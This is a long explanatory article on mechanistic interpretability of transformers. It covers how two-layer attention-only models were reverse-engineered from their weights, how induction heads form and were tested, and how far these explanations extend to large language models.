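# From small transformers to frontier models: how far mechanistic explanations carry

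## Small models, large models and what would count as explaining them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a trained network, change some of them, and try to work out which steps lead from input to output. Most of this work now concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. Developers choose a transformer's architecture and training data, but training produces the procedure it follows, in the form of millions or billions of numerical weights.

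Researchers have explained some very small transformers in detail. No one has a comparable account of how a frontier model (one of the most capable language models of its time) responds to the full range of requests people make. Whether explanations of small models carry over to large ones depends on how the two differ and on what researchers accept as an explanation.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

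A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Most readers would continue the sentence "Anna rang Ben, and Ben thanked" with "Anna".

Software called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A word and the space before it often make one token, but the division can be odd. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space and two tokens ("R" and "alph") without one. Suppose the sentence about Anna comes to seven tokens, counting the comma.

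For each token the model looks up a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied the list has 768 entries; in large models it can have tens of thousands. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Nothing happens in the stream itself. It holds the sum of the starting vector and whatever the layers have added so far:

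stream after the last layer = token vector + sum over all layers of (attention output + MLP output)

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer consists of several attention heads, which work independently and in parallel. At the position of "thanked", a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at that position and each earlier one. These comparisons produce weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The head uses the weights to average a third vector, the value, across the same positions, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at "thanked". If nearly all the weight falls on "Anna", information about Anna becomes available where the model makes its prediction. Elhage and colleagues point out that which positions a head attends to and what it copies from them are separable, so researchers can study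 each on its own. The best-known type is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. At the second "Ben" in the example, it would favour a comma.

The other half of a standard layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector there by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a non-linear function to every entry (these entries are the neurons), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Researchers associate MLP layers with transforming information and recalling facts, though the division of labour with attention is loose.

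After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. If the next token in the text is "Anna" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, about 0.69; at 0.05 it would be about 3.0. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a very large amount of text.

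Leaving out all the layers helps show what they contribute. Elhage and colleagues begin with such a zero-layer model, which can only predict the next token from the current one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Given "thanked", it could at best favour words that commonly follow "thanked", since no information about Anna can reach that position.

To write a longer text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs again. A long answer therefore takes hundreds or thousands of runs, each depending on the tokens chosen before it.

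### What counts as an explanation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Either ability is enough, so the definition is very broad. Someone who can make a model more polite by adjusting one vector inside it meets the definition, even though they may be far from able to predict its behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

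For the example sentence, "the model names the other person" describes behaviour. A mechanistic explanation has to say what particular parts of the network do, for example that a head at the last position attends to the name that occurs only once and copies it. This claim may be false, but it is specific enough to test. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts work as mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and also intervenes on them to support a causal claim.

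A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections said to carry out a particular computation. Here it might consist of one head that marks the second "Ben" as a repetition, a later head that uses that mark to attend to Anna instead of Ben, and the connection between the two heads.

Ablation tests such a proposal by removing or replacing a part and measuring the effect. For example, researchers can set the output of the later head to zero, or to its average over many other texts, and check whether the probability of "Anna" drops. Elhage and colleagues also used ablation to decide what they could ignore. When they removed the contribution of certain paths through two heads in succession, the loss of their two-layer model hardly changed, so they focused on the individual heads.

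Activation patching replaces internal values with values from a different run of the same model. For example, researchers can run the model on "Clara rang Ben, and Ben thanked", but overwrite the output of the later head with what it produced on the sentence about Anna. If the model now answers "Anna", that head was carrying the name. Researchers usually measure this effect with a difference of logits. If the logit of "Anna" minus that of "Clara" is 4 on the Anna sentence, −4 on the Clara sentence and 2 in the patched run, the patch has recovered (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)), or 75 per cent, of the difference. This figure is specific to this pair of sentences, and a head that carries names here may do something else in computer code.

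Faithfulness is how closely an explanation or circuit reproduces what the model itself does, mistakes included. If the model gives "Ben" the higher probability in some variant of the sentence, a faithful circuit must do the same. Researchers often require a circuit to be both necessary and sufficient. It is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when values from an altered input replace everything outside it. Either test can mislead. For example, if two heads can each do the same job, ablating one may change very little, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that it plays no part.

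Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour under study. That range describes the field in general, not any one model. They also treat completeness, the share of the behaviour that the identified parts account for, separately from whether those parts have the causal effects claimed for them. A circuit may pass every test on a hundred sentences about Anna and Ben and still omit a backup route that matters on the next hundred.

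### Three differences that "the gap" runs together

People often speak of a gap between the small models that researchers understand and the large ones they don't. Typical examples of the two differ in at least three ways, and these differences need not occur together.

Small and large models differ in size and architecture. The models in Elhage and colleagues have at most two layers, while GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 96. Components in different layers can feed into one another, so the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of layers. Two layers form one pair, while 96 form 4,560. The small models are also attention-only, meaning that they lack the MLP layers that hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues add that the share of a large model they can study with their method must be smaller than the remaining third,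 because many attention heads interact with MLP layers. They had found the neurons in those layers hard to interpret and suspected superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Many recent models also use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token through a few of many small MLPs. Barez and colleagues note that patching one such layer may change which experts later layers select, which makes it hard to tell what the patch itself did.

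Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers (with MLP layers) of very different sizes, from two-layer models to models with more than a billion parameters. They found that loss falls smoothly as the parameter count grows, so performance doesn't show where "small" ends. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. But the loss is an average over a great deal of text, and two models on the same curve could work quite differently inside.

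Small and large models also differ in their tasks. On a synthetic task, an artificial training problem with a known rule, the researcher knows the right answer to every possible input. Addition modulo 12, the arithmetic of a clock face, has only 144 possible inputs. The model may still find its own way to compute the answers. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition using a Fourier transform, a method based on waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Ordinary text has no such rule. The best continuation depends on grammar, facts, style and chance, and there is no list of all inputs to check. Open-ended use is even less constrained, since people may type anything, the output may run to pages, and often no single answer is correct.

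Task and model size can vary independently. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) varied the task by training transformers on random walks on graphs and on text generated by a series of simplified language models, from a four-layer transformer down to a table of which word follows which. As the data became simpler, the exponents that relate loss to scale changed steadily in one direction. They measured loss and did not study mechanisms, but their design shows that researchers can study tasks between toy arithmetic and the whole of written language.

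The last difference, and the easiest to overlook, is in how much researchers want to explain. They can ask why the model prefers "Anna" to "Clara" in one sentence, what probability it gives each of the fifty thousand tokens there, or what probabilities it gives on any text. The broader questions are harder to answer, and model size is not the only reason. Elhage and colleagues ask whether they "fully understand" their one-layer models. They answer that no algorithmic mystery remains, and that they understand the models in the way one can understand a huge linear regression or a large database. They can write out what each head does as tables over pairs of tokens, but a single table has around 2.5 billion entries, far too many for anyone to hold in mind. Whether the tables completely explain a small model depends on whether an explanation has to be short.

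If a method works on a clock-arithmetic model but fails on a chatbot, the failure could come from the MLP layers, from the lack of a known rule, or from a stricter demand on the explanation. All three change at once between the two models, so comparing them doesn't show which one caused the failure.

### Four cases

The table lists four combinations of model and task. "Large" here means any full transformer trained on general text, up to and including frontier models.

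| Case | Example | What researchers can check an explanation against | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, synthetic task | A small transformer that adds modulo a prime | The known rule, and often every possible input | Detailed accounts, some of them later revised |
| Small model, ordinary text | The two-layer attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues | The weights, and the model's predictions on samples of text | Detailed accounts of the main mechanisms |
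| Large model, narrow prompt set | Sentences on the pattern of "Anna rang Ben, and Ben thanked" | The model's own answers on that set | Partial circuits |
| Large model behaving freely | A long answer to an unrestricted question | The model's own output, with no rule and no full list of inputs | Fragments |

The two-layer attention-only models in the second row should not be grouped with the arithmetic models in the first, even though they are very small and their makers call them "toy" models. Elhage and colleagues trained them on the dataset that Kaplan and colleagues describe, which contains 20.3 million web documents (about 23 billion tokens) gathered by following links that Reddit users had rated well. The patterns that the researchers read from the weights of their one-layer models reflect this data. They include fragments of LaTeX and HTML, and the completion of "K" to "Knesset" when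 "Israel" has occurred earlier. These models are therefore evidence that researchers can read mechanisms out of weights when the training data are as messy as the web. They are weaker evidence about large models, because they lack MLP layers, which hold most of a large model's parameters.

Even the first row is less settled than the word "detailed" suggests. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers explained small networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition, and how two later papers in turn found the existing explanations incomplete, even though the rule was known exactly.

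In the third row, researchers usually collect many prompts of one type, average the effects of their interventions over them, and obtain a circuit for the task as a whole. Newer methods trace the computation behind a single prompt, which allows more natural inputs but gives less general results. Both approaches usually explain the choice of one particular token. Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many generated tokens as an open challenge, and such behaviour makes up most of the fourth row. Compute is a further obstacle. They report that training the sparse stand-in networks behind one such method can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with nine billion parameters, and frontier models have far more parameters.

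## Two-layer attention-only models read from their weights, 2021

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied attention-only models mostly from their weights, rather than by the common method of feeding in inputs and recording what happens inside. They multiplied a model's weight matrices together until the products related tokens directly to other tokens, then read off what each attention head does. They began with a model with no layers and added attention layers one at a time, up to two.

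These models have no MLP layers. The equations also leave out biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling of the stream each time a layer reads from it). The team considered this a superficial change. One can fold biases into the weights, and layer normalisation is a fixed linear operation except for one scaling factor that varies with the input. However, this factor makes it hard to compare the importance of paths through different layers.

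### Tables over pairs of tokens

A model without layers consists of two matrices. The embedding matrix W_E turns a token into a vector of 768 numbers, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns a vector into about 50,000 logits. If t is the current token, written as a long list with a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, then

logits = W_U W_E t

The product W_U W_E is a table that scores every possible next token for each current token. The training loss is lowest when these scores approximate the log-probabilities of bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens. The table has around 2.5 billion entries, but its two factors contain only about 77 million numbers in total, so the model has to compress the bigram statistics. Every larger transformer also contains this product, as the direct path from embedding to unembedding. There it mostly supplies bigram statistics that more general rules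 miss, such as "Obama" following "Barack".

Adding one attention layer with 12 heads gives

logits = W_U (1 + head 1 + … + head 12) W_E t

Here "1" stands for the stream bypassing the layer unchanged. Multiplying out the bracket turns the product into a sum of 13 terms. One is the direct path from the input tokens to the logits, and each of the others passes through a single head on the way. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. Because the terms add up, researchers can study them one by one.

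Written out, the contribution of one head to the logits at position i is

sum over positions j of A(i, j) × W_U W_OV W_E t_j

A(i, j) is the weight with which position i attends to position j, and W_OV is the product of the head's value and output matrices. The head gets these weights by exponentiating and rescaling a set of scores:

score(i, j) = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) t_j

W_QK is the product of the query and key matrices. Each head can be written as two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the score for one token attending to another. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives an attended token's effect on the logit of every possible next token.

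The model as a whole is not linear, because its attention patterns depend non-linearly on the input. To get around this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once, saving all its attention patterns, and running it again with those patterns fixed. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, which makes the expansion valid. Explaining where the patterns came from requires a separate analysis of the QK circuits.

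Together, the two tables describe skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier source token, the current token, and the next token whose probability changes. For instance, when the source is " Ralph" (with a leading space) and the current token is "R", a head can raise the probability of "alph". The entries can be hard to interpret because scores for different current tokens have no common scale, and an entry near zero may only mean that another head already has the same effect.

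Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. To detect this without reading billions of entries, the team looked at the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, but in one model the eigenvalues of 10 of the 12 heads were predominantly positive. The team notes that the measure is imperfect. For example, the matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but its second diagonal entry is −1, so the second token would lower its own logit.

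The tables also account for errors that would look strange to someone who saw only the model's outputs. Suppose a head attends from both "in" and "at" to an earlier "keep", and attending to "keep" raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head then promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but also "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". It cannot avoid this, because its effect is the product of one number for the pair (current, source) and another for the pair (source, next). Another head or the direct path can offset some of the error. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes a different remedy, attention with a term for three tokens at once. Elhage and colleagues found such bugs often but did not measure how much they add to the loss.

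### How two layers make an induction head

Second-layer heads read a stream to which the first-layer heads have already written. If they made no use of this, a two-layer model would just be a one-layer model with more heads. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition between heads, for which *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives compact definitions:

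- Q-composition: the earlier head's output passes through the later head's query matrix and changes what that head attends to.
- K-composition: the output passes through the key matrix and changes how a position matches incoming queries.
- V-composition: the output passes through the value matrix and changes what information the later head moves.

In V-composition, a second head moves information that a first head has already moved. The combination behaves like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, their composition fetches information from two tokens back. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a single head in this way because they alter the attention pattern.

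The induction heads in the two-layer model that the team reverse-engineered depend on K-composition. Let P be a first-layer head that always attends to the previous token, and write e_j for the embedding of the token at position j. After the first layer, ignoring other heads, the stream at position j is

e_j + W_OV(P) e_(j−1)

That is, each position now carries a trace of the token before it. A second-layer head at position i that takes its query from the current token gives position j the score

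e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK W_OV(P) e_(j−1)

The second term, which comes from K-composition, compares the current token with the token *before* position j. If the matrix W_QK W_OV(P) produces large values when the two tokens are the same, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

Suppose a model reads the sequence A B C D A, preceded by the special start token that these models place before every text. At the last A, it has to predict what comes next. For simplicity, this example assumes that a match contributes a score of 6 and everything else contributes 0.

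| Position | Token | Trace left by the previous-token head | Score from the final A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none | 0 |
| 1 | A | start | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | 6 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 |
| 4 | D | C | 0 |
| 5 | A | D | 0 |

Exponentiating gives about 403 for position 2 and 1 for each of the other five, so the head puts 403/408, or 99 per cent, of its attention on position 2. It copies the token at that position, B, rather than the trace of A that produced the match. If full attention to B would raise B's logit by 4, the head adds about 3.95, which multiplies the odds of B by about 50. In a text with no earlier A, the head attends to the start token, whose value vector is small, and adds almost nothing.

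Unlike the copying heads of the one-layer model, this mechanism doesn't need any learned statistics about B. It works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training, because it relies only on repetition in the current text. This reliance also causes mistakes, such as favouring a comma after the second "Ben" in the earlier example, which the rest of the model has to outweigh.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes another way some transformers can get the same result, an induction head based on Q-composition. A first-layer head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its *position*. The second-layer head uses this position in its query to find the position after it. This mechanism requires position information in the residual stream. The models of Elhage and colleagues add that information only when they compute queries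 and keys, so a head can attend to the previous position but cannot use this second mechanism.

A one-layer model cannot build either version, since its keys depend on a single token and its position. It might still solve the same task another way, but Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove a limit on this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token. To do this without error on inputs of length n, a one-layer transformer needs the product of its number of heads, vector length and bits of precision to grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can do it with a constant number of heads, a constant vector length and precision that grows with the logarithm of n.

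The proof uses the transformer as a messaging protocol. Alice holds k random bits, Bob holds an index, and Bob must name the bit at that index after one message from Alice. Alice's bits fill every second place of the input, and Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and another at the end. A transformer that solves the induction task must output that bit at the final position. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at that position is a weighted average, so Alice can summarise her share of it in one vector and one number. Any successful protocol needs a message of at least k bits, so the summaries and the transformer must grow with k.

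The theorem describes growth, so it doesn't rule out one-layer solutions in small cases. For a one-layer model with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits of precision, the product of these three figures is about 147,000, far above the 2,048 tokens that the models of Elhage and colleagues could read at once. The absence of induction heads in these one-layer models is therefore an observed result of training, not a consequence of the theorem. Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments with similar results, in which two-layer transformers learned the task and one-layer transformers struggled to.

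### Checks, and a published correction

Elhage and colleagues measured composition from the weights. For K-composition between a first-layer head and a second-layer head, the composition score is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV belongs to the earlier head, W_QK to the later one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A high score means that the later head is sensitive to the directions in which the earlier head writes. The team subtracted the score expected for random matrices. In the original diagram, only K-composition stood out, and only with a single first-layer head, the previous-token head. Most other heads appeared to work alone.

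That diagram was wrong, as co-author Chris Olah later explained in a note attached to it. To save computing time, the team's software had rearranged the order of the matrices in the product, which doesn't affect traces or eigenvalues but does change the norm. As a result, the program accidentally measured how far an induction head's query uses the same subspace as the previous-token head's output. This is almost a test for induction heads in particular, and it filtered out other kinds of composition. In the corrected diagram, composition with the previous-token head remains as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The original diagram had therefore given the false impression that the induction mechanism was nearly the only interaction between heads.

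Other two-layer models also have more elaborate wiring than the minimal version. Ablations in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) showed that one first-layer head feeds three second-layer heads, and another feeds two of the same three. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) constructs a two-layer transformer whose second layer selects positions where several preceding tokens match, rather than just one.

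Elhage and colleagues checked the induction heads' behaviour on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Nothing in the training data looked like this sequence, and statistics about which words follow which were useless for predicting it. They considered it probably the hardest test one could set the heads. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier repetition.

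The eigenvalues provided a further check. If the account is right, an induction head needs a K-composition term that matches identical tokens and an OV circuit that copies them, so both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads were at the positive extreme on both measures. The researchers worried that this check might be circular, because they had first noticed these heads through their strong K-composition. But a high composition score only shows that a matrix is large, and a large matrix could just as well have negative eigenvalues.

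They also needed to justify ignoring virtual heads. No pair of heads showed much V-composition in the original diagram, but many small effects might add up. An ordinary ablation can't remove a path that exists only in the expanded equation, so they ran the model several times with its attention patterns fixed. First they saved every head's output without adding it to the stream, which left only the direct path. Each head had therefore computed its output from the embeddings alone, and adding the saved outputs in the next run restored only the single-head paths. The remaining difference from the full model came from paths through two heads, and it was small. Among the single-head paths, those through the second layer mattered most.

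Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the procedure cannot measure Q- or K-composition. The previous-token head still determines where the induction heads attend, but the saved patterns already include its effect. The result therefore justifies neglecting two-step copying in this model, but not treating its heads as independent. Researchers later tested the induction account more strictly with a method called causal scrubbing.

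The same method of reading weights has since worked on masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides rather than generating text from left to right. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examined six of these models. A hidden position has no current token to match, so the heads compare neighbouring tokens instead, and first-layer heads supply both the query and the key. The term for this comparison contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention scores of the selected heads, while every other term stayed below 2.4.

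### Why the expansion doesn't simply scale

Path expansion writes the two-layer model as a sum small enough for a person to survey. With the attention patterns fixed, a path can pass through any of H heads in each layer or skip the layer, so L layers give (1 + H)^L paths. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas had derived the same structure nine months earlier in *Attention is not all you need* (2021). Their formula also counts the paths by length, with C(L, l) × H^l paths passing through exactly l heads, where C(L, l) is the number of ways to choose l of the L layers.

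Two layers of 12 heads give 13² = 169 paths, of which 1 is direct, 24 pass through one head and 144 pass through two. A model with 96 layers of 96 heads, the dimensions of GPT-3, has 97^96 paths, or more than 10^190. These include 9,216 paths through one head, about 42 million through two and about 126 billion through three, and each path has its own table over pairs of tokens.

This count also leaves out how the attention patterns arise. In the two-layer model, the query and key of a second-layer head can each contain the token itself or the output of any of the 12 first-layer heads, so that head's scores alone involve 13 × 13 = 169 combinations. Higher layers have even more combinations, and these depend on attention patterns produced by non-linear steps in earlier layers.

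Dong and colleagues found some evidence that nearly all paths through an attention network are negligible, which would make their large number matter less. They trained six-layer attention networks with two or three heads per layer to memorise label sequences, sort letters and find the outer points of a set, then measured how well random samples of paths of a given length performed by themselves. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. They concluded that these networks behave like collections of shallow ones. However, an induction head also counts as a path of length one in this expansion, even though it can't find its target without a head in the layer below. A model that relies on short paths may therefore still need long chains of heads to decide where to attend. Results from small networks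 trained on three synthetic tasks are also weak evidence about which paths a large language model uses.

MLP layers cause a different problem, because the expansion depends on linearity. If a function f is linear, f(a + b) equals f(a) + f(b), so a layer's output can be split into a part for each input. A neuron that sets negative values to zero isn't linear. Given 3 − 2 it outputs 1, but given 3 and −2 separately it outputs 3 and 0, which sum to 3. So its output doesn't divide cleanly among the heads and tokens that contributed to its input.

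Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, object that work such as that of Elhage and colleagues often makes unrealistic assumptions about the model, so it is unclear how much carries over to real ones. They extended the expansion to transformers with MLP layers by replacing each non-linear block with polynomial approximations around its separate inputs and keeping the rest as a remainder. They then extracted tables of bigrams and skip-n-grams (the longer relatives of skip-trigrams) from GPT, Llama and OLMo models without running any text through them. But the remainder need not shrink as the polynomials become more detailed, so Chen and colleagues describe the result as a rewriting of the model, not an approximation. The number of paths also still grows exponentially with the number of layers. A 96-layer transformer has 2^192 paths, around 6 × 10^57, if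 each attention layer and each MLP layer is treated as a single block.

The MLP layers are also too large to leave aside. With a stream of d dimensions, the query, key, value and output matrices of an attention layer hold 4d² weights. An MLP layer expands d numbers to 4d and reduces them back to d, which takes 8d² weights, two thirds of the combined total. Elhage and colleagues describe their lack of progress on these layers as a major weakness. If they had understood individual neurons, they could have used the same matrix products to find which tokens excite a neuron and, in the last layer, which logits it changes. But they could rarely say what a neuron responds to. The main exception was a group of neurons about 5 per cent of the way through the model, many of which respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

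The residual stream adds to the difficulty. Halfway through a 50-layer model, there are 100 earlier neurons and 100 later ones for each dimension of the stream. The earlier neurons can affect the later ones only through these relatively few dimensions, so the researchers expected the stream's contents to be unusually hard to interpret.

### What might carry over

Elhage and colleagues nevertheless expected part of their method to work on large models. In a model with MLP layers, attention heads can still read what other heads and the embeddings have written to the residual stream. Some circuits in full transformers appear to consist almost entirely of heads, and researchers can expand these even if they understand nothing else in the model. Elhage and colleagues also reported that large models contain many induction heads, formed in the same basic way, by K-composition with a previous-token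 head. They promised the evidence in a second paper and cautioned that all this might cover only a small portion of a large model.

Scores computed from the weights alone were less informative in a somewhat larger model. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied GPT-2 small, a full 12-layer transformer, and chose pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact. The composition scores of these pairs were not reliably higher than those of randomly chosen heads. The interaction showed in the scores only when the researchers split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. One component of a head that suppresses repeated names scored five standard deviations above that head's average. In most of the suppressing heads they examined, removing the highest-scoring component weakened the suppression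 by 7 to 14 per cent. This approach worked for the Q- and V-composition they examined but not for K-composition, which induction heads use.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, got further by comparing each score with an exact chance level. For a stream of d dimensions, the squared score expected by chance is 1/d. Wang applied this to all pairs of heads and neurons in seven models, the largest of which, Pythia-6.9B, has about 130 billion candidate connections. The strongest links between heads included the known induction circuits, although the search used no information about them. Removing one group of closely linked heads eliminated 94.7 per cent of a model's copying from context. In six models, deleting two dimensions of the stream that Wang had located from the scores eliminated 82 to 96 per cent of the model's ability to perform induction.

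The map is feasible at this size because it scores only pairs and doesn't multiply out longer paths. A score means little by itself, since between 70 and 89 per cent of head pairs were far above or below the chance level. The weights determine which parts can influence each other, but researchers still have to run the model on a particular text to find out which connections it uses.

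## The argument from small models to large ones for induction heads, 2022 to 2026

In March 2022, Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the second paper that Elhage and colleagues had promised. It proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning occurs when a model uses earlier material in the same input to improve its predictions, without any change to its weights. For example, a user can paste in a few examples of a task and have the model do the next one. If the proposal was right, a circuit from a two-layer model would account for one of the most useful abilities of far larger models.

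Literal copying alone could hardly do this. Olsson and colleagues suggested that heads in larger models apply the same rule to things that are similar rather than identical. A literal induction head completes A B … A with B, while a fuzzy one would complete A* B* … A with B, where A* resembles A and B* resembles B. If A* and B* were English words and A and B their French translations, for example, the head could help to translate a sentence word by word. The team called its evidence preliminary and indirect.

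### How the team defined the heads and the learning

Elhage and colleagues had identified induction heads partly from their weights. This was too difficult in models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention the head gives to that token. In a large model, the term therefore describes what a head does on this test, and its mechanism is inferred. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and the team had seen evidence in GPT-2 of the version that uses Q-composition and copied positions.

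Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. One is few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers a model gives after a prompt with several worked examples. The other is how the loss changes along ordinary text, where later tokens are usually easier to predict than early ones. Olsson and colleagues chose the loss because it doesn't depend on a selection of tasks. Their score is how much lower the average loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. A difference of 0.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm) means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, on a geometric average.

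The two measures can disagree. If an article mentions an unusual surname twenty times, the later mentions are easy to predict, and an induction head is well suited to predicting them. But in the prompt "hot cold, up down, big", the answer, "small", doesn't appear, so the model can't copy it and has to work out from the examples that the task is to give opposites. Such prompts are rare in ordinary text, so success on them barely affects the average loss.

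### An abrupt change early in training

The team analysed snapshots of 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and some were trained on a second dataset containing only books. The full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The team used a few more models to test a change to the architecture.

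In models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly. Its score was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice, and placed it at approximately 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models. Heads with high prefix-matching scores formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no such change.

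Individual predictions changed as one would expect from new induction heads. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

The coincidence in timing may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that the models might at this moment be learning to combine heads across layers in general, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They found no scheduled change in the training settings that explained the timing, although the learning rate rose until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the small models' phase change. They also trained all the models on the same tokens in the same order, except in the experiments with the second dataset.

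The timing is also much less precise for large models. The small models have 200 snapshots, about 50 million tokens apart, but the full-scale models have only 14 or 15, each typically taken after twice as many steps as the one before. For full-scale models with up to 16 layers, the snapshots around the phase change fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies between 2.5 and 5 billion. Induction heads could form a billion tokens before or after the improvement, and the two would still look simultaneous.

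### Changing the architecture and removing heads

To go beyond correlation, the team made induction heads easier to form. Their "smeared key" architecture replaces the work of the previous-token head by mixing each key with the one before:

k_j → σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here k_j is the key at position j, and σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns during training. If σ(α) is 0.5, half the key at B in the sequence A B … A comes from A. This lets a query for A match the key at B within a single layer.

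With smeared keys, one-layer models went through the phase change and acquired the in-context learning they had lacked, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before. If induction heads were only one of several major contributors, part of the improvement should have come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues reported that the results matched their hypothesis instead, but concluded only that induction heads are the *minimal* mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. Larger models could contain other mechanisms, and the team tested smeared keys only in one- and two-layer models.

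Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time from the small models at different points in training. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the beginning of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads improved the in-context learning score. They suggest that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for in-context learning to predict correctly. The score is a difference between two losses, so a model can improve its score by getting worse at predicting the 50th token.

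Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, because in-context learning could come from attention and MLP layers working together, and removing a head would disrupt the whole interaction. In one six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction, which the team couldn't explain.

No such ablations exist for the full-scale models. The computation needed for a complete set grows as the parameter count to the power of 1.33, so the 13-billion-parameter model would need about 10,000 times as much as the smallest full-scale model.

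### The step to large models

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning and that they contribute the majority of it. For small attention-only models, they rated the evidence for both claims strong and causal. For small models with MLP layers, they rated the evidence strong and causal for some contribution, but medium and causal for a majority contribution. For large models, they rated the evidence for both claims medium. It was correlational and mechanistic for some contribution, but only correlational for a majority contribution.

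The paper also gave examples of heads in the 40-layer model that met the definition of an induction head but also did something more abstract. When the model read the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the earlier translation of the word that came next, despite differences in word order. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85 but its copying score was only 0.20, perhaps because later layers process its output further.

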